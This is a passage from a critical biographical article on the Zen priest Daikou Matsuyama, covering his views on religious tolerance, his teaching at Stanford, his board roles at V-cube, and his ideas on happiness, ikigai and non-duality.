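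The record since the Second World War is much better, and Matsuyama was describing the present. Still, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a group that drew partly on Buddhism, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. United Church of Christ in Japan's *Unification Association Concerns Aired at the Vatican* (2011) describes twelve delegates of Japanese churches, including a lawyer, who travelled to Rome to discuss the Unification Church and other groups they considered cults. They went in February 2011, the year of Matsuyama's own audience. In 2022 a man who blamed the Unification Church for ruining his family shot dead the former prime minister Shinzo Abe. These cases involve violence, money and pressure on members, however, and have little to do with whether different faiths can live side by side.

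Matsuyama's claim is easiest to defend if it is limited to ordinary people in postwar Japan, who visit temples and shrines and eat Christmas cake without feeling any contradiction or bothering their neighbours. The mixture of Shinto and Buddhism that he praised also survived the Meiji government's attack on it, as the shrines on temple grounds show. Most of the persecution came from rulers who feared a rival loyalty or wanted a single official creed, which fits his view that the harm starts when people insist on one thing.

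His explanation is harder to defend. If an old and tolerant Japanese outlook kept the peace, it should have done so in 1619 and 1868. The 1947 constitution, which guarantees freedom of religion and separates religion from the state, is a more plausible explanation. So is the small number of people in Japan who belong to religions that demand exclusive belief, since respect is easier when few people think their neighbours' beliefs are wrong. Christians are only about 1% of the population. Contrasting tolerant Japanese with intolerant foreigners also risks overgeneralising. The Dalai Lama raised a similar objection at the symposium that April, according to his office, when a psychologist contrasted independent Westerners with interdependent Asians. He said that there are altruistic Americans and self-centred Asians.

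## Business, university and technology audiences, 2014 to 2026

Matsuyama has also spoken to audiences outside religion and tourism. Stanford University says he has given talks at foreign embassies in Japan and at the Foreign Correspondents' Club, but it gives no dates or subjects. The earliest dated event of this kind is the January 2014 meeting of the World Economic Forum, an annual gathering of politicians and company chiefs in Davos, Switzerland. It took place a few weeks before the interfaith ekiden.

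It is unclear what Matsuyama did at Davos. One of his biographies says he "participated" and the other says he "attended", but neither mentions a session. Meditation was in fashion at Davos that year. The Guardian's *Goldie Hawn and a Buddhist monk teach meditation to the elite at Davos* (2014) describes a session at which Richard Davidson, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, showed a chart suggesting that flu vaccines work better in people who have meditated. Davidson wanted a worldwide media campaign to teach people that well-being can be learned. The monk in the headline was very probably Matthieu Ricard, a French monk of the Tibetan tradition.

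Matsuyama is easy to confuse with Shoukei Matsumoto, another Buddhist monk. According to the World Economic Forum's *Shoukei Matsumoto*, Matsumoto sits on one of the Forum's councils and is a visiting professor for AI at the University of Bonn.

### Books, lists and awards

Matsuyama has written three books for general readers. Stanford University's *Meet the Kyoto Faculty* gives their titles in English as *Forget What's Important First: 30 Zen Teachings for the Wavering Soul* (2014), *Strolling around Zen Gardens in Kyoto* (2016) and *Introduction of ZEN for workers* (2016). Also in 2016, Nikkei Business, a Japanese business magazine, put him on its list of a hundred people creating the next generation.

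Also in 2016 he became a fellow of the US-Japan Leadership Program, which holds conferences for younger leaders from the two countries. In 2017 Kyoto University of Art and Design, which had helped Taizo-in choose its painter, made him a visiting professor. He went to Israel in 2018 as a delegate of a "Young Leaders Program", though it is unclear who ran the program or what he did there. In 2019 he received an award from Japan's Commissioner for Cultural Affairs and the Shigemitsu Award from the Japan Society of Boston.

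These honours are probably all real, since a false one would be easy to expose. But his biographies don't give the judges' reasons, and programmes for young leaders tend to pick people others have already picked. The list may therefore reflect fewer independent judgements of his work than its length suggests.

### Teaching for Stanford

As a visiting lecturer at Stanford, Matsuyama has taught since 2018 in Kyoto, where the university runs a programme for its own students. Stanford University's *OSPKYOTO 19* describes his course, a one-week practicum in zazen with limited places. The students sit in the early morning at Taizo-in, clean the temple and learn to rake its dry gardens. They also visit Ryoan-ji, the temple with the famous rock garden, for a private viewing and a workshop. On the last night they are due to sit in Myoshin-ji's Dharma Hall until morning.

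The course is worth one unit, and students either pass or get no credit. A course on Kyoto's gardens by Catherine Ludvik, a scholar of Japanese religion on the same programme, carries three or four. A Stanford unit normally stands for about thirty hours of work. Even if the students spent all of that time meditating, they would do only about as much as Matsuyama did in a single week at Heirin-ji. That is still a good deal more than most visitors to Taizo-in do, and the students, unlike those visitors, have to return the next morning.

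Ludvik and Matsuyama also taught students from Williams College, in Massachusetts, who were in Kyoto in January 2019. According to Williams College's *Zen with Catherine Ludvik and Daikou Matsuyama*, Ludvik lectured on the history of Zen and on Buddhist art, including fusuma-e.

### V-cube and esa

Matsuyama joined V-cube as an outside auditor in March 2021, became a director on its audit committee in March 2023, and became an ordinary outside director in March 2024, according to the company's annual securities report of 30 April 2026. Stanford University dates his seat as an outside director to 2021, which is not quite right. It also calls V-cube "a tech startup", which does not quite fit a company that goes back to 1998 and first listed its shares in 2013.

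V-cube sells products and services for remote meetings. It resells Zoom, supplies software for building video into other companies' services, and runs online events such as shareholders' meetings. It also sells Telecube, a soundproof booth for taking calls in an office or a public place. V-cube's annual results presentation, *2025年12月期 決算説明資料* (2026), reports that about 40,000 booths have been installed so far.

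An outside director votes on a company's major decisions and supervises its executives, ideally with no ties to them, but does not run the business. V-cube said it chose Matsuyama for his ethical perspective as a priest, his view of well-being and his experience abroad. In 2025 he attended all fourteen board meetings and all five meetings of the committee on appointments and pay. He owned no shares in the company. V-cube paid its five outside officers fixed fees totalling 23.7 million yen, an average of about 4.7 million each.

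V-cube lost 3.7 billion yen in 2025, and its debts exceeded its assets for the second year running. In April 2026 it appointed outside experts to investigate about $5.4 million in consultancy fees that an American subsidiary had paid in connection with the subsidiary's Nasdaq listing. V-cube reported that its president at the time had promised the subsidiary financial support in the company's name without the board's approval, and that it could not confirm what work the fees had paid for. By then, American prosecutors and the US Securities and Exchange Commission had subpoenaed the subsidiary. The inquiries were still going on when V-cube filed its report.

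The report does not accuse Matsuyama of anything, and a director cannot vote on a promise he has not been shown. A priest's ethical perspective is also of limited use in board meetings if the important decision is made elsewhere. V-cube did, however, list the board's supervision of management among its weaknesses, and stronger supervision by outside directors among the remedies.

It is uncertain whether he is still a director of V-cube. His latest term began on 31 March 2026 and was due to last about a year. But V-cube's filing of 22 May called a shareholders' meeting for 15 June to approve a buyout by an investment company, and Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Decision on Delisting, etc* (2026) set 1 July as the date for removing V-cube from the exchange. Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Delisting Date of V-cube,Inc. stock* (2026) explains that the buyer planned to merge the shares in a ratio that would leave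 every other shareholder with less than one share, making the buyer the sole owner. Independent directors exist largely to protect outside shareholders, and V-cube was about to have no outside shareholders, so he may well have left.

His other company post is at esa, where he became an outside auditor in August 2023 and was still serving in April 2026. V-cube's report gives only the company's name, but it is probably the Tokyo firm that recycles mixed plastics. A Japanese company auditor (*kansayaku*) need not be an accountant. Shareholders elect auditors to monitor the directors' conduct and the accounts, and auditors attend board meetings but have no vote. Since January 2024 Matsuyama has also headed an association for spreading Zen internationally, which may be connected to the overseas Zen hall he once described to IHCSA Café.

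No dated statement by Matsuyama on AI or the technology business has been found in Japanese or English, and his positions at companies are not evidence of his views on either subject.

### The happiness fraction

Matsuyama told IHCSA Café his best idea for a business audience years before he joined a board. He said happiness is like a fraction, with what you have gained on top and what you want underneath, and that the Buddhist way is to make the bottom number smaller.

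Suppose somebody wants ten things and has four of them. Their happiness is 4/10, or 0.4. Doubling what they have raises it to 8/10, or 0.8, and halving what they want raises it to 4/5, which is also 0.8. The two results are equal for any gains *G* and wants *W*, because 2*G*/*W* = *G*/(*W*/2).

So the arithmetic does not favour the Buddhist way over the ordinary one, and for small steps it favours getting more. One more gain takes this person from 0.4 to 5/10, or 0.5, while dropping one want takes them only to 4/9, about 0.44. Matsuyama needs another reason to focus on reducing wants, and there are at least two good ones. You can give up a want without anybody's permission, while a promotion usually requires it. Gains also tend to create new wants. If the person doubles what they have from four to eight but then wants twenty things, they are at 8/20, which is still 0.4.

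The fraction is undefined for someone who wants nothing, because it divides by zero. The more serious problem is that a person who has learned to expect one meal a day, and gets it, scores a perfect 1. An employer could use the same reasoning to argue that nobody needs a pay rise. The advice is much better for people who already have plenty, so it may suit a Davos audience better than most.

It is also less distinctively Buddhist than it sounds. In 1890 the American psychologist William James proposed a fraction of the same form, measuring self-esteem as success divided by pretensions, and he too pointed out that one can raise it by lowering the pretensions.

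### Growth and ikigai

The fullest record of what Matsuyama tells people in industry is *Japan as ONLY one*, the text of a lecture for a symposium on enzymes. Amano Enzyme's programme, *第26回 酵素応用シンポジウム* (2025), gives the date as 13 June 2025 and lists him after Karin Markides, the president of a science university in Okinawa, and before talks on such subjects as the regulation of food enzymes. Matsuyama had some connection to the subject as a former student of sake, and in the lecture he names enzymes and fermentation as fields in which Japan leads the world.

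He argues that Japan can't be number one again and should aim to be the "only one" by doing what nobody else does. In the English version, he says Japan is "probably in the best situation in the world", but the Japanese phrase is more modest, closer to "the least bad". He thinks Japan's stability looks good compared with American division, Europe's economic troubles, and the wars in the Middle East and Eastern Europe.

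He then distinguishes two meanings of growth. He says the world has taken it to mean getting bigger, while Japan, above all in the martial arts, has pursued *jiko kensan*, or self-improvement, which aims at becoming better than you were rather than beating somebody else. With populations falling, he thinks pursuing size can only become a scramble for shares of the same pie.

This argument has some merit, particularly for a Japanese company with a shrinking home market. But he writes that the population is falling in all the major developed countries, when in 2025 it was still rising in the United States, Britain and France. An economy can also grow while its population falls, because each worker can produce more. His history is selective too. Judo and kendo do teach self-cultivation, but they also have points, referees and champions, and the samurai who developed the older arts had a strong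 interest in defeating their opponents.

Matsuyama sat on the committee that advises V-cube's board on pay. The company's bonus scheme for 2026 pays executives nothing if sales fall below 95% of the target. This suggests how hard it is to apply a different idea of growth in a boardroom, though it would be unfair to expect a priest to persuade a struggling company to drop sales targets.

His next subject is *ikigai*, a reason for living. He says it tends to arise where three things overlap: what you like, what you are good at, and what pleases other people. The diagram popular in English usually adds a fourth circle, what you can be paid for. Matsuyama leaves money out, which is refreshing in front of an audience from industry but less helpful to a listener who has a dull job and a mortgage to pay.

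He supports the idea with a bestseller about Ogimi, an Okinawan village famous for long lives, where the residents all turned out to have an ikigai. This is weak evidence, because asking healthy old people about their purpose in life can't show what happened to those who had a purpose and died at sixty. Ogimi's diet and climate might also explain its residents' long lives just as well. Better evidence comes from Toshimasa Sone and colleagues, who followed some 43,000 adults in north-eastern Japan for seven years. They reported in 2008 that people without ikigai were about 50% more likely to die, after adjusting for health and habits. Illness can make people lose their sense of purpose before it kills them, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. But Matsuyama's claim that ikigai matters for a secure and fulfilling life is much more modest than the claim that it makes people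 live longer.

### Non-duality and the West

Matsuyama considers non-duality (*funi*), the Buddhist teaching that apparent opposites are not two separate things, the most important idea for a divided world. He says Western philosophy basically offers a choice between good and evil or black and white. In his view, this is convenient, but society is more complicated, and people who take this thinking to its conclusion never stop fighting. Non-duality means seeing things as they are, as one.

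This is often good advice about quarrels. Two departments that blame each other may well share the same problem. But some questions have only two answers, such as whether a company's accounts are true, and a director has to vote for or against.

Matsuyama's contrast between a West that divides and a Japan that does not fails as a description of Western philosophy. Aristotle, who gave the West its rule that a statement is either true or false, also taught that a virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. Spinoza argued that mind and body are one substance seen in two ways, and Hegel built a system on overcoming oppositions. The contrast is also itself an either/or division. Matsuyama claims only that Japan has cultivated non-duality, which is fair, since the idea did not start there. One of its best-known sources is the *Vimalakirti Sutra*, an Indian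 text in which a series of holy men explain the teaching and the layman Vimalakirti, asked for his own view, says nothing.

He also argues that Japan and India are the only G20 members with a polytheistic base, and that this gives Japan both the ability and the duty to offer the world a many-sided view. China is the obvious counterexample, since a great many people there make offerings to local gods, Taoist immortals and Buddhist bodhisattvas. Most Chinese do not call themselves religious, but neither do most Japanese, and Japan qualifies only if visiting shrines and temples counts as much as professing a belief, a standard that would include China too. If only professed belief counts, Japan probably doesn't qualify, and even India becomes doubtful. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2021, only 7% of Hindus said there are many gods, and most of the others said there is one God with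 many manifestations.

The argument would have a gap even if the list were right, because a polytheistic base evidently does not guarantee that people see things from many sides. India has many gods and has also had a great deal of religious violence.
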